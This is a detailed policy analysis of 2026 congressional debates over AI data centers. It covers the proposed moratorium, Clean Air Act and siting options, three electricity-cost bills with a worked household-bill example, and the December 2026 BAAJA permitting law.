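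EPA has been loosening this system. According to Siegel, it proposed in the spring to let data centers start construction before getting permits, and it also proposed reducing the requirements for consulting the public. Congress could block the first change by defining "construction" in the Clean Air Act to include foundations and other early work. It could also lower the threshold for generators at data centers, or set emission limits for them directly.

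In late July EPA declared that generators that do not sell power to the grid are exempt from the act's acid rain standards. The statute covers units that produce electricity "for sale," so EPA's reading is plausible for a company that powers its own site but more doubtful when a separate firm sells the power to a data center next door. A bill could close the gap by dropping the words "for sale" for large generators. This would have little effect on acid rain, because natural gas contains very little sulfur. But operators would have to continuously measure and report their emissions, information that neighbors of these sites often lack.

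The Clean Air Act has a large advantage over the moratorium bill because it already lets private citizens sue a company that builds a major source of air pollution without a permit. Congress could therefore tighten the act without depending entirely on Trump's EPA to enforce the changes, especially if it wrote the limits into the statute instead of leaving the EPA to set them.

Limiting data centers' water use would be harder. The Safe Drinking Water Act sets standards for tap water, and the Clean Water Act limits what a site can discharge into rivers, but states decide how much water a data center can use. Pallone objected that officials had reportedly approved data centers without any analysis of their water use, so he might start by requiring one. Any change to the Clean Water Act would need the cooperation of the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, which has jurisdiction over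 it.

He has also criticized EPA for trying to speed up approval of new chemicals for data centers, including PFAS, which are very long-lasting synthetic compounds. EPA must review new chemicals before companies manufacture them, and a bill could require the full review regardless of intended use.

Cities, counties and states decide where a data center may go. The federal government gets involved mainly when a project needs federal land, money or a permit, such as one to fill wetlands. No federal agency has general power to approve or reject a site. To regulate siting, Congress would have to create that power, or at least set conditions that developers must meet, and choose an agency to enforce them. EPA and the Energy Department are the obvious candidates.

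Congress could not order town councils to apply the new standards, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government cannot order state or local officials to carry out a federal program. Congress could instead regulate the developers, for example by forbidding a company to start construction until it had published its expected power and water use, studied the noise and held a public hearing.

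The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is a partial model. It leaves decisions on cell towers with local governments but requires them to decide within a reasonable time and to give written reasons for a refusal. That law mostly helps wireless companies, while Pallone's version would presumably help residents, who, he said, "feel that they're not being consulted."

Federal standards would matter most when one town rejects a developer and the developer moves to a neighboring town, the problem the AI Now Institute raised. A national minimum would give developers less to gain by moving, but it would not stop them if the next county wanted the tax revenue.

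State commissions, not FERC, set the electricity rates that households and most data centers pay. Pallone said in June that families should not see their bills rise "by a single cent" because of data centers. To guarantee anything like that, Congress would have to amend the Federal Power Act to let FERC control how utilities divide costs among their retail customers, and many states would fight this. The bill with the most support, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would only require states to consider a standard.

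FERC took a first step in June 2026 by telling regional grid operators to draft plans for data center demand. Pallone said this "may have promise" but would take months, if not years. His own plan is unlikely to be quicker. Even if Congress passed a law in 2027, FERC would normally need a year or more to write rules under it, and the companies would probably challenge those rules in court.

### The talks with technology companies

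Before the election, over about four months up to late July, Pallone's staff met with companies including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They asked about energy consumption, environmental effects and commitments to local communities, Siegel reported. Most of the companies were "providing a lot of information," Pallone said, "but not SpaceXAI."

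On 28 July Pallone wrote to Musk about Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centers in the Memphis area, where the company had run gas turbines before seeking air pollution permits. He asked for documents on the sites' emissions, power and water use, details of the turbines' permit applications, and permission to visit. Pallone denied targeting Musk for being a Trump ally and said that SpaceXAI had been the least willing to answer. He has a decent reason to single out the company anyway, since its use of the turbines is a clear example of the practice he wants to regulate.

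As ranking member, Pallone could request information but not compel it, so Musk was free to ignore the letter and the other companies chose what to hand over. Their cooperation is a good sign for his plan, but cooperating was easy because he couldn't check their answers, and none of the companies has had to respond to an actual proposal from him.

### What a chair could do from January

The chair sets the subject of a hearing and invites most of the witnesses, though the minority can call a few. As chair, Pallone could question company executives about their turbines or ask the head of EPA to defend the permit changes. He could also hold a hearing on the moratorium bill without committing to a vote on it.

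No data center hearing appears to have been announced for 2027, but that means little so far because the new committee cannot organize until the House meets in January. The law firm K&L Gates expects investigations to increase under the Democrats (*Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, 2026).

Pallone could also send his questions again, this time with the power to compel answers. Under House rules, a committee can issue a subpoena by majority vote or delegate the decision to its chair, and Energy and Commerce has delegated it in recent Congresses. A subpoena can cover emissions records, contracts with utilities and the nondisclosure agreements that developers sign with towns. A company cannot refuse to comply because it promised a business partner secrecy. A determined chair could therefore get much of what the moratorium bill would require in its quarterly reports without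 a new law, though only for one point in time and only from the companies he picks. Committees can compel testimony and documents but not site visits, so Pallone could not use a subpoena to get inside Colossus.

The plan's weak point is enforcing subpoenas. If Musk defied one, the House could vote to hold him in contempt and refer the case for prosecution, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to bring charges. The House could also sue, which might take a year or more. Most companies would rather negotiate over the documents than fight the House, so subpoenas will probably still produce a good deal of material, though slowly.

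At the committee's most famous hearing, in April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told one of its subcommittees that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The testimony did lasting damage to the industry's reputation, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco until 2009. Hearings on data centers could influence state regulators and town councils much sooner, because these officials are deciding on projects now and often have little information about them.

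### How much the threat is worth

Pallone is using the threat of a moratorium to bargain for strong rules. The main difficulty is that anyone who can block the rules can also block the moratorium, since both have to pass the same Senate and go to the same president. Some Republicans would vote for rules on costs but never for a moratorium, and hardly anyone would vote for a moratorium but against the rules. The companies' lobbyists know that if the rules fail in the 120th Congress, a moratorium will almost certainly fail too.

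Pallone can't be sure of his own committee either. If it keeps its 54 seats and Democrats get a share in line with their 60 percent of the House, they will have about 32. If all the Republicans opposed a moratorium, five Democrats could defeat it by joining them, because a tied vote fails. Castor has said that she does not support one. Ocasio-Cortez, who also sits on the committee, will probably push for one. She told Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*, that she was "surprised and very encouraged" by Pallone's endorsement.

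The lack of support from party leaders hurts Pallone most once a bill leaves his committee. Jeffries had not endorsed a moratorium when he last spoke about it in the summer. Pallone could report one out of committee, but the Speaker could then deny it a floor vote, and the companies would have no reason to make concessions to avoid it. Pallone dismissed the question of whether he was out of step, telling Siegel that "everyone is concerned about data centers." That is true, but members who are concerned won't necessarily vote for a moratorium.

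The threat is more credible over a longer period. A company that breaks ground in 2027 expects to use the site well into the 2040s, and the next president takes office in January 2029. If Pallone's committee had a moratorium drafted and debated by then, a Democratic president could sign it early in the term. Companies also face state and local halts, which Trump cannot veto. Some might accept strict federal standards in the hope of calming local opposition, which could help Pallone more than any threat he can make in Washington. Google and Microsoft have endorsed the Ratepayer Protection Act, but that is weak evidence that they would accept stricter rules, because state regulators could reject the act's standard.

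Pallone could make the threat more believable by publishing a bill that sets a deadline for Congress to act and lists the rules that would satisfy him. So far he has spoken only of "sufficient" or "strong" rules, which makes it hard for a company to know what it would gain by conceding. The vagueness also leaves him open to criticism from groups that want a halt, which have every reason to call any compromise too weak. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Food & Water Watch had already urged members to vote against the Ratepayer Protection Act in June, Siegel and Portuondo reported.

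### Brett Guthrie's case against a halt

Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the committee's outgoing Republican chair, rejects the moratorium but not all regulation. In June, a spokesperson called the moratorium "not the answer" and said it risked "slowing innovation" as the United States competes with China. Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that Guthrie was still firmly opposed on 18 November, the day after McGovern's press conference.

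Guthrie thinks the country has to build quickly. In an April article, republished as *Chairman Guthrie Op-Ed* (Guthrie, 2026), he described his committee as focused on "winning the global race for AI dominance," and the title called for more baseload power, which comes from plants that can run around the clock. But he also thinks the industry will lose public consent if households pay for its growth. A developer should arrive "eager to grow alongside a community, not looking for handouts," he said (E&E News, *Committee sets vote on data center, grid bills*). His remedy was to write into law the pledge Trump had obtained from technology companies to pay for their own power (Quiñones, *Guthrie doubles down on data center energy legislation*, 2026).

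Guthrie has his own reasons to take the complaints seriously, as his district is among the country's data center battlegrounds, according to *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026). He made his committee the center of the debate in Congress while Republican leaders hesitated over the issue before the midterms, according to *Messaging on data centers is hard. This committee offers a safe space* (Davidson, 2026). In September the committee held a hearing on a bill to make data centers pay for their water and for upgrades to water systems. Pallone supported the bill's aim but called it "woefully inadequate" on the environment.

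Some Republicans on the committee have been less receptive. In June Pallone said they had opened an investigation on the theory that China was behind Americans' opposition to data centers. He replied that his constituents were "real people, with real worries." The local votes in November support him, since foreign propaganda is unlikely to explain restrictions in so many places.

Guthrie's argument about China is much stronger against a halt than against Pallone's rules. A permit requirement might delay some turbines by months, and a water study might move a project to a wetter county, but most construction would continue. The argument also has little bearing on who pays. Guthrie and Pallone both backed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which the committee approved 52–0 in July. They disagree over whether federal law should go beyond costs to cover air, water and siting. To pass those broader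 rules, Pallone will need Republican votes in the Senate, which he has not yet tried to win.

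## Bills on who pays for and supplies data centers' electricity

Almost everyone in Congress agrees that data centers should not raise other people's electricity bills. Members wrote several bills in 2026 to prevent this, and three matter most for 2027. The Ratepayer Protection Act would require states to consider charging data centers the full cost of the infrastructure they need. The GRID Savings Act would put payment rules into federal law. The GRID Act, a separate bill, would require data centers to stop using the grid, which for many developers would work much like a moratorium.

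### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A utility's customers pay rates that cover its spending on power lines and substations, plus a profit that regulators allow. When the utility connects a large load (a customer, such as a data center, whose demand is big enough to need special grid arrangements), it may have to build a substation and strengthen lines many miles away. If regulators treat these upgrades as part of the shared grid, all ratepayers help pay for them.

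A data center can also make power itself more expensive. In much of the country, utilities buy electricity in regional markets, where every seller receives the price of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand. A big new customer makes a more expensive plant necessary, which raises the price for everyone. Several regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay plant owners to keep their plants available in later years, and tight supply raises those prices too. The $9 billion that Pallone cited in June is probably mostly this kind of cost.

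But a data center also helps pay for the grid that already exists, which lowers other people's bills. A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how these effects combine. Suppose a utility's customers use 8 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, and a new data center drawing about 230 MW around the clock uses another 2 million. The existing grid costs $200 million a year, and the upgrades for the data center add $50 million a year. The utility divides grid costs according to use. The market price of power rises from $40 to $45 per MWh. A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay:

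| Part of the yearly bill | No data center | Everyone shares the upgrades | Data center pays for the upgrades | Data center stays off the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing grid | $250 | $200 | $200 | $250 |
| Upgrades | $0 | $50 | $0 | $0 |
| Power | $400 | $450 | $450 | $400 |
| **Total** | **$650** | **$700** | **$650** | **$650** |

Sharing the upgrades costs the household $50. If the data center pays for them, the household breaks even, but only because the data center's contribution to the existing grid happens to offset the higher price of power. Even with the data center paying for all the upgrades, the household would be $50 worse off if the price of power had risen to $50, and $50 better off if it had not changed. So there is no general answer to whether data centers raise bills.

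If the data center closed after five years, while the utility was still paying off the upgrades, the remaining customers would owe the whole $50 million a year, or $62.50 a year for this household.

*GRID Savings Act*, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's one-page summary of the bill, puts data centers at 4.5 percent of US electricity use today. It also says that utilities expect demand to grow by 166 GW by 2030, up from the 24 GW they forecast a few years ago. The new forecast is probably too high, because developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project. These duplicate requests can also raise other customers' charges, because a utility that builds for a data center that never arrives will try to recover the money from them.

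### The White House pledge

The Trump administration has addressed data centers' electricity costs mainly through the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Companies that sign it promise to pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure their data centers need "no matter what," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pallone Backs National Moratorium on AI Data Centers* (2026). The seven signatories are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (now SpaceXAI).

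The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is voluntary, and its signatories do not include the developers that build data centers and lease them to AI companies. The energy industry "largely greeted it with a shrug," according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, although the pledge had already complicated plans for at least one major transmission line. In 2026, both parties wanted to turn the pledge into law but disagreed over how binding to make it.

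### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor introduced H.R. 9340 on 18 June 2026. It would add a standard to the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978. Under that law, Congress lists policies for setting electricity rates, and each state's utility commission must hold a hearing on them and decide whether to adopt them. A commission can decline if it explains why.

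The standard in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), the text prepared for the committee's vote in July, would require a utility to charge a data center the "full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve it. The data center would still owe the money if it canceled its contract or stopped buying power, and it would have to provide a financial guarantee or a contribution before the utility started building.

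The standard would apply only to data centers that have a peak demand of 100 MW or more on one site or campus and that request power or sign a contract after the bill becomes law, so existing data centers could keep their current terms. States would have one year to start considering the standard and two years to decide.

The bill exempts a state from considering the standard for a given utility if the state has already adopted a comparable one, held a proceeding on one, or put one to a vote in the legislature. This makes sense for a state like Ohio, whose regulators in 2025 ordered new data centers in one utility's territory to pay for most of the capacity they request even if they don't use it. But a state that considered a similar rule and rejected it would also be exempt.

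The bill's text would have required states to consider standards for dividing up data centers' electricity costs, as Edwards wrote in Newsweek. The bill is weak partly for a constitutional reason: Congress can make state commissions consider a federal standard (*FERC v. Mississippi*, 1982) but cannot order them to adopt one (*Printz*). A binding rule would have to come from a federal agency.

The standard might not fully protect households even in states that adopted it. In New Jersey and many other states, independent companies own the power plants, and utilities buy electricity on the market. A utility there usually has no "generation upgrade" to charge for, so every customer would still pay for a rise in market prices. This bill alone would not achieve Pallone's goal of no increase at all.

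### Why Senate Democrats blocked it

After the committee's unanimous vote, the House passed the bill 417 to 3 on 16 September under suspension of the rules. Many Democrats who voted for it wanted something stronger. E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* quoted Rep. Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, calling it "a good first step" while asking for a binding requirement. Pallone said much the same, according to CREFC's *House Committee Advances Data Center Energy Bill*.

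Sen. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, tried to pass the bill in the Senate the next day by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the ranking member of the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, objected because he thought the bill did not go far enough, and he proposed an alternative (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy*).

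On 30 September the Republican leadership tried again with a cloture vote, which got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. Four Democrats voted for it: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. Republicans held 53 seats, so every Republican must have voted yes.

Majority Leader John Thune said it was hard to see any reason for the block except "the desire to deny Republicans another win in an election year," according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said Democrats wanted to make data centers cover their own costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim."

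Schumer was right about the text, since every state could have considered the standard and rejected it. Thune also had a point, because the bill would not have prevented Congress from passing a stronger one later, and nearly every House Democrat had just voted for it. The Democrats' best argument was that passing a weak bill might have reduced the pressure on Congress to pass a strong one.

Later events mostly favored the Democrats. Husted had told the Senate that "no other options remain," but two senators from each party had introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) that same month. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their power and grid upgrades. Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability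 and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). BAAJA was a much larger bargain about permits, so the block may not have caused it, but the block evidently did not prevent a stronger law.

### The GRID Savings Act

Heinrich introduced the GRID Savings Act, S. 5199, on 30 July 2026. It would give FERC authority over how very large customers connect to the interstate transmission system and one year to write the rules. Utilities could not opt out, which addresses the main complaint about the Ratepayer Protection Act.

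Edwards described the bill as requiring data centers of 150 MW or more to cover associated grid costs. The text of the U.S. Senate's *GRID Savings Act of 2026* (2026) is weaker than that in one way but applies more broadly, to any new or expanded non-residential load of that size, including a steel mill. The bill measures demand without subtracting the output of a company's own generators, so building them would not bring a load below 150 MW.

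It is weaker because the customer would get back what it pays for upgrades to the wider network. The bill says that those costs "shall be credited back against transmission service charges." FERC's standard rules for power plants work the same way, with the plant's owner paying up front and recovering the money over time through lower transmission charges. Most of the cost of the upgrades therefore falls on everyone who uses the network. The customer would still pay 100 percent of the cost of facilities that connect it to the grid or serve it alone.

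Paying up front still protects other customers if a data center closes early or never opens, and the bill would also require financial security against that risk. But the up-front payment doesn't make the data center bear the final cost of the network upgrades. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's official summary, *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*, mentions the payment but not the credits.

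Suppose that in the invented example, connection facilities account for $10 million of the $50 million a year and network upgrades for the other $40 million. Once the credits ended, the household would pay about $690, only $10 less than if all customers had shared all the costs. The Ratepayer Protection Act's standard is stricter on this point, at least in states that adopt it.

The bill would also let a data center connect sooner if it agreed to limit its power use, and let it pay for part of a planned regional line in return for a right to use the line. FERC would have to protect other customers from the cost of speculative and duplicate requests.

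The largest exemption is for ERCOT, the grid that covers most of Texas and is mostly outside FERC's control. Texas is already one of the biggest data center markets and has its own law on large loads, but the exemption would still make it more attractive to developers who disliked the federal rules. The threshold may also contain a loophole, because it applies to demand "behind a single point of interconnection." A 280 MW campus with two separate 140 MW connections might not be covered.

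### The GRID Act

Hawley and Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GRID Act, S. 3852, in February 2026. They wanted to protect households from data centers' costs by keeping the centers off the grid. They said families should not have to "bankroll Big Tech's electricity and infrastructure costs" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs*).

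The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026) would not let a private company "build, own, operate, or maintain" a data center of 20 MW or more unless all the center's energy, including backup power, came from sources separate from the grid. The rule would start 180 days after enactment.

The bill would stop new data centers of 20 MW or more from connecting to the grid, as Edwards wrote, but it would also require existing ones to leave the grid within ten years. Until then, each would need a yearly certificate from the energy secretary stating that the site did not raise other customers' rates. The secretary would study the site's effect on local power prices, its demand at peak hours and how the utility had divided the cost of connecting it. An operator whose site did raise rates could still get the certificate by paying credits to offset the effect.

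The certificates would be a lot of work for the Energy Department, which would have to repeat the studies every year for every large data center in the country. The bill sets no deadline for the secretary's decision, so delays at the department could leave a data center in violation through no fault of its operator. A department sympathetic to the industry could also approve every certificate.

The bill defines a new data center as one that is "not yet operational," so a half-built campus would count as new. Its owner would have a strong reason to open it within the 180 days and then apply for a certificate.

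The bill would exempt data centers run by large federal agencies or their contractors, so the Energy Department could keep its El Capitan supercomputer on the grid. State universities would probably be exempt too, because the bill applies only to private entities. But it applies whether or not a data center is used for AI, so it would cover an ordinary 60 MW cloud site, which the moratorium bill might not.

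### Why the GRID Act comes closest to a moratorium

The GRID Act would let a developer with its own power plant keep building, an exception the moratorium bill lacks. But most developers plan to use the grid, at least for backup, and few could replace it in 180 days. Makers of large gas turbines have order backlogs of several years, and a nuclear plant takes much longer. A data center also needs power almost every hour of the year, so without the grid its owner would have to build spare capacity for when equipment failed. The GRID Act would therefore halt these developers' construction until they had found a complete power supply of their own.

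The GRID Act would be harsher on existing data centers than the moratorium bill, which lets them operate indefinitely. It also has a clear penalty of at least $1 million a day, whereas the moratorium bill has none. The minimum penalty comes to $365 million a year, which would be ruinous for a 20 MW site that might spend around $9 million a year on electricity at $50 per MWh. A 1 GW campus would spend about $440 million at that price, so its owner might consider paying the penalty, although the government could ask for more than the minimum.

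The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers, called the bill "a troubling shift." It pointed out that regulators had so far tried to adjust grid rules, and that operators increasingly had to pay the full cost of upgrades. The objection is reasonable if the aim is lower bills. In the invented example, the household pays $650 whether the data center pays for its upgrades or stays off the grid, but staying off the grid would cost the data center much more.

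Data centers that leave the grid would still affect households. Many companies would choose gas turbines, which could raise the price of gas for power plants and home heating. The turbines would also expose neighbors to more of the air pollution that people in Memphis have complained about. The sponsors seem to have anticipated the pollution, because the bill requires each generator to meet environmental laws based on its "actual use and emissions," which would make it harder to pass off a permanent turbine as temporary.

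The main terms of the three bills are:

| | Ratepayer Protection Act | GRID Savings Act | GRID Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Evans (R), Castor (D) | Heinrich (D) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) |
| **Threshold** | 100 MW | 150 MW | 20 MW |
| **Applies to** | Data centers with new contracts | Any new or expanded non-residential load | New and existing private data centers |
| **Main requirement** | States consider charging the full cost of upgrades | Customer pays up front, with credits for network upgrades | All power comes from off the grid |
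| **Exemptions** | States that have already considered it | Most of Texas | Federal agencies and their contractors |
| **Status** | Passed House, blocked in Senate | Introduced | Introduced |

All three bills will expire when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January. The two Senate bills do not appear to have advanced since their introduction.

### What federal regulators are doing

FERC started work on large loads before Congress did. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it to write a rule to connect data centers to the grid faster. Heinrich and Mike Lee of Utah, the Republican chair of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, supported the request in a joint letter, according to the committee's *Heinrich, Lee Back DOE Proposal Requiring FERC Action on Large-Load Grid Connections* (2025). The proceeding began largely as a way to build data centers faster, though it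 also aimed to protect ratepayers.

In the June 2026 "show cause" orders that Pallone called promising, FERC told regional grid operators, which run the grid and power markets across one or more states, to fix or justify their rules for connecting large loads. *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* (Siegel, 2026) reported that FERC also signaled that it cared about protecting ratepayers.

The GRID Savings Act would remove two limits on these orders. The orders do not apply in places without a regional operator, including most of the Southeast and with it Georgia, one of the busiest states for data center construction. FERC's authority is also open to dispute, because connecting a data center involves both transmission and the retail service that states regulate. Heinrich's bill would settle the question for loads of 150 MW or more by stating that FERC has jurisdiction.

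### What Democrats may bring back in 2027

The GRID Savings Act is the only one of the three bills that a leading Democrat has publicly promised to pursue. Heinrich told Siegel in August that it would be a top priority if he became chair of the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which is now likely. "Pledges are great, but show me the reality," he said. He also wanted to deal with data centers' water use and their commitments to local communities, which overlaps with Pallone's plan.

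BAAJA, which Heinrich helped write, now does part of what the GRID Savings Act was meant to do. He could still reintroduce the bill to cover other large loads or fill gaps in the new law, but it is less urgent than it was in August.

Heinrich, the senator most likely to run the committee on energy, does not support a moratorium and would rather set terms for data centers than stop them. He told Siegel that a moratorium would push data centers to "the places with the lowest standards" and into communities with the least ability to resist. The AI Now Institute used the same concern to argue for a national halt, and it is a reason against one only if Heinrich meant that data centers would move to other countries.

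The fate of the other two bills is harder to predict. Blumenthal could reintroduce the GRID Act with or without Hawley, but neither appears to have announced plans to. Tarnowski, of the R Street Institute, told Edwards that voluntary standards would not be enough for many Democrats and that a push for federal mandates was more likely. That doesn't favor the Ratepayer Protection Act in its current form.

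The House's *Power for the People Act*, another option for Democrats, would promote separate electricity rates and separate grid-connection queues for data centers. Separate rates would make it easier for a state commission to see what costs data centers create and charge them accordingly. Lauren Bridges, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, told Edwards that Democrats would probably pursue separate rates, along with limits on shifting costs to other customers and changes to tax incentives.

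## The December 2026 permitting act and the split among Democrats

Two weeks after McGovern called for a halt to new data centers, Congress passed a law that will probably help companies build them faster. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) makes it easier to get federal approval for power lines, pipelines, power plants and other large projects. Little of its text concerns data centers, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called it "very much a data center bill" because a power shortage is the biggest obstacle to opening AI sites.

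Trump evidently agreed. The day after the Senate passed the bill, he predicted "tremendous amounts of new building" and added, "We are going to fight very hard for the data centers." Symons (2026) quoted these remarks in *The BAAJA Data Center Trap* as a warning to House Democrats. Still, 46 of them voted for the bill, which would have failed if they had voted against it.

### How the act passed

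Senator Martin Heinrich wrote the act with Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Lee of Utah and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia. The four lead the Senate's energy and environment committees. They introduced the bill on 30 September after a long negotiation that had broken down at least once.

In February, the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors faster permitting, described the breakdown in *How to create real permitting certainty* (2026). Whitehouse and Heinrich had paused the talks because the Trump administration was using the permit system to block offshore wind farms. Democrats had little reason to accept a deal if the president could later cancel the projects they cared about. The final act makes federal permits hard to revoke, which helps protect wind farms from Trump but could also make it hard for the next president to revoke permits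 for data centers.

On 18 November, the day after McGovern's press conference, the Senate tried to agree on a schedule for voting on amendments. The agreement needed unanimous consent, and Oregon Democrats Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley blocked it because it left out their amendment to keep data centers off public land, according to *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger, 2026), published by the conservation group Center for Western Priorities.

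The objection delayed the bill by only a day. The Senate passed it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, without voting on the amendment. Wyden blamed Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026). Symons blamed all four sponsors, two of them Democrats, and wrote that they had blocked every amendment, including their own update to the bill. Heinrich and Whitehouse had a motive to do so, since a popular amendment could have cost the bill Republican votes.

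The Senate did not vote on the amendment, so nobody knows how many senators would bar data centers from even some places, a much smaller step than a moratorium. At least nine members of the Democratic caucus must have voted for the bill itself, because Republicans held only 53 seats.

The senators put their text into H.R. 2347, a House bill about taxes on damages paid to victims of sexual abuse. Because the House had already passed that bill, it could accept the Senate's version in a single vote, with no committee stage. *Roll Call 332* (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) still lists the vote under the bill's old title, the Survivor Justice Tax Prevention Act.

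Before that vote, the House had to adopt a special rule for the debate. It did so on 1 December by only 213 to 210, and Jared Golden of Maine was the one Democrat in favor, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026). The other 45 Democrats who supported the bill that evening did not vote for the rule. Members usually vote with their party on rules, whatever they think of the bill. If two of the members who voted for the rule had voted against it, the bill would have stalled, perhaps until Democrats took over in January.

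The final vote was 249 to 176. Incumbent's *H.R. 2347, as amended (Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026)* (2026), a voting record that draws on the Clerk's roll call, gives these totals:

| | For | Against | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 202 | 11 | 5 |
| Democrats | 46 | 165 | 3 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **249** | **176** | **8** |

If 37 of the 46 Democrats had switched sides, the bill would have failed by one vote. Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

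### Shorter reviews and fewer lawsuits

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must study a project's likely effects and hear from the public before approving it. These reviews often take five years or more. BAAJA sets tighter deadlines for them and exempts projects in which the federal government is only slightly involved, according to the Associated Press report *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (MPR News, 2026). Opponents will generally have 150 days to challenge an approval in court.

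Hakeem Jeffries warned that the bill would cut the time to sue from five years to 150 days. The existing limit was six years, according to a memo on the bill by the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026). Bookbinder strongly opposed the bill but did not think the new deadline was a serious problem, because people who have followed a review can decide within 150 days whether to sue. NEPA cases would also go straight to a federal appeals court, where opponents can start with a one-page petition.

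Bookbinder was much more worried about what courts could do once a case reached them. He argued that the bill would make what remained of NEPA unenforceable. But he was writing on 30 October about the bill as introduced, and the Senate passed a revised text three weeks later.

Lawyers at Arnold & Porter reached a milder conclusion about the revised text in a memo that C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group, sent to the committee leaders on 28 November. They expected NEPA to remain a meaningful part of how agencies justify their decisions, and found that the bill mostly left alone the remedies available under other environmental laws. A resident who thinks a pipeline will pollute a river may therefore get less help from NEPA but can still sue under the Clean Water Act. C2ES Action supported the bill and paid for the memo, so it isn't a neutral source, but the lawyers did acknowledge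 some real changes, including a heavier burden of evidence on states when courts review their decisions about a project's effect on water quality.

Most data centers will gain little from shorter reviews of their own sites. A company that builds on private land and buys power from the local utility often needs no federal approval, so NEPA never applied to its site. But a gas pipeline that crosses a state border needs approval from FERC, and a power line through a national forest needs a permit from the Forest Service. BAAJA will help data centers mainly by speeding up projects like these. Even after they are approved, they take years to build.

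### Data centers on public land

The act could affect a data center much more directly if it is on federal land, because the developer then needs federal permission to build at all. Symons wrote that developers had filed 35 applications for data centers on public land by late November. The Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, handles these applications.

One of the largest proposals is Project Beehive, near Price, Utah. Valar Atomics, a nuclear startup, wants to put 456 small reactors on more than 9,000 acres of public land and use their roughly 9.6 GW to power a data center complex (Weiss 2026, *The Senate permitting bill would lock in data centers and nuclear waste*). The United States has fewer than 100 commercial power reactors operating, so there is good reason to doubt that Valar will build anywhere near that many on a normal schedule. Weiss was concerned that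 the bill would make an approval almost impossible to undo. A speculative project could then keep its claim to the land for years.

Rep. Brittany Pettersen, a Colorado Democrat, objected that the bill would advance Trump's plans for drilling and data centers on public land, MPR News reported. Symons wrote that it would give Trump "unprecedented new powers" to build data centers there. That is probably an overstatement, since developers were applying to build on public land before the bill passed. But the act gives them faster reviews and more secure permits, which may still attract many more applications.

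On the day the four senators introduced their bill, Wyden introduced a separate one to ban data centers on public lands (*Wyden Introduces Bill to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*, 2026). His bill will expire on 3 January with the rest, but he can reintroduce it. A public-land ban is much easier to defend than a national moratorium because the government would be acting as a landowner, and a company with only a pending application has no permit to lose. But the ban would not affect most of the buildout, because most data centers are on private land. House Democrats could also try to block approvals through the Interior Department's spending bill, which Pingree's subcommittee writes.

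### Power lines and the charge for data centers

Many Democrats supported the act because of its provisions on transmission lines. The windiest and sunniest places are often far from cities, so wind and solar farms depend on long transmission lines, which are hard to get permits for. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the text the Senate passed, has sections on permitting and planning transmission lines and on connecting new power plants to the grid more quickly. Even Bookbinder thought the bill "significantly improves federal transmission policy."

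C2ES Action said economic modeling it had commissioned showed lower electricity prices for households and lower carbon emissions from power plants. Opponents mainly replied that the act also helps gas pipelines and gas-fired power plants, and that until 2029 Trump's agencies will decide which projects to favor. Whitehouse said he wanted the act to produce more renewable energy, which Trump "has not been keen to support" (Portuondo 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). The guarantee Heinrich and Whitehouse won protects wind farms' existing permits. It doesn't help a wind developer whose application the administration rejects, although the act also has a section on unreasonable permitting delays.

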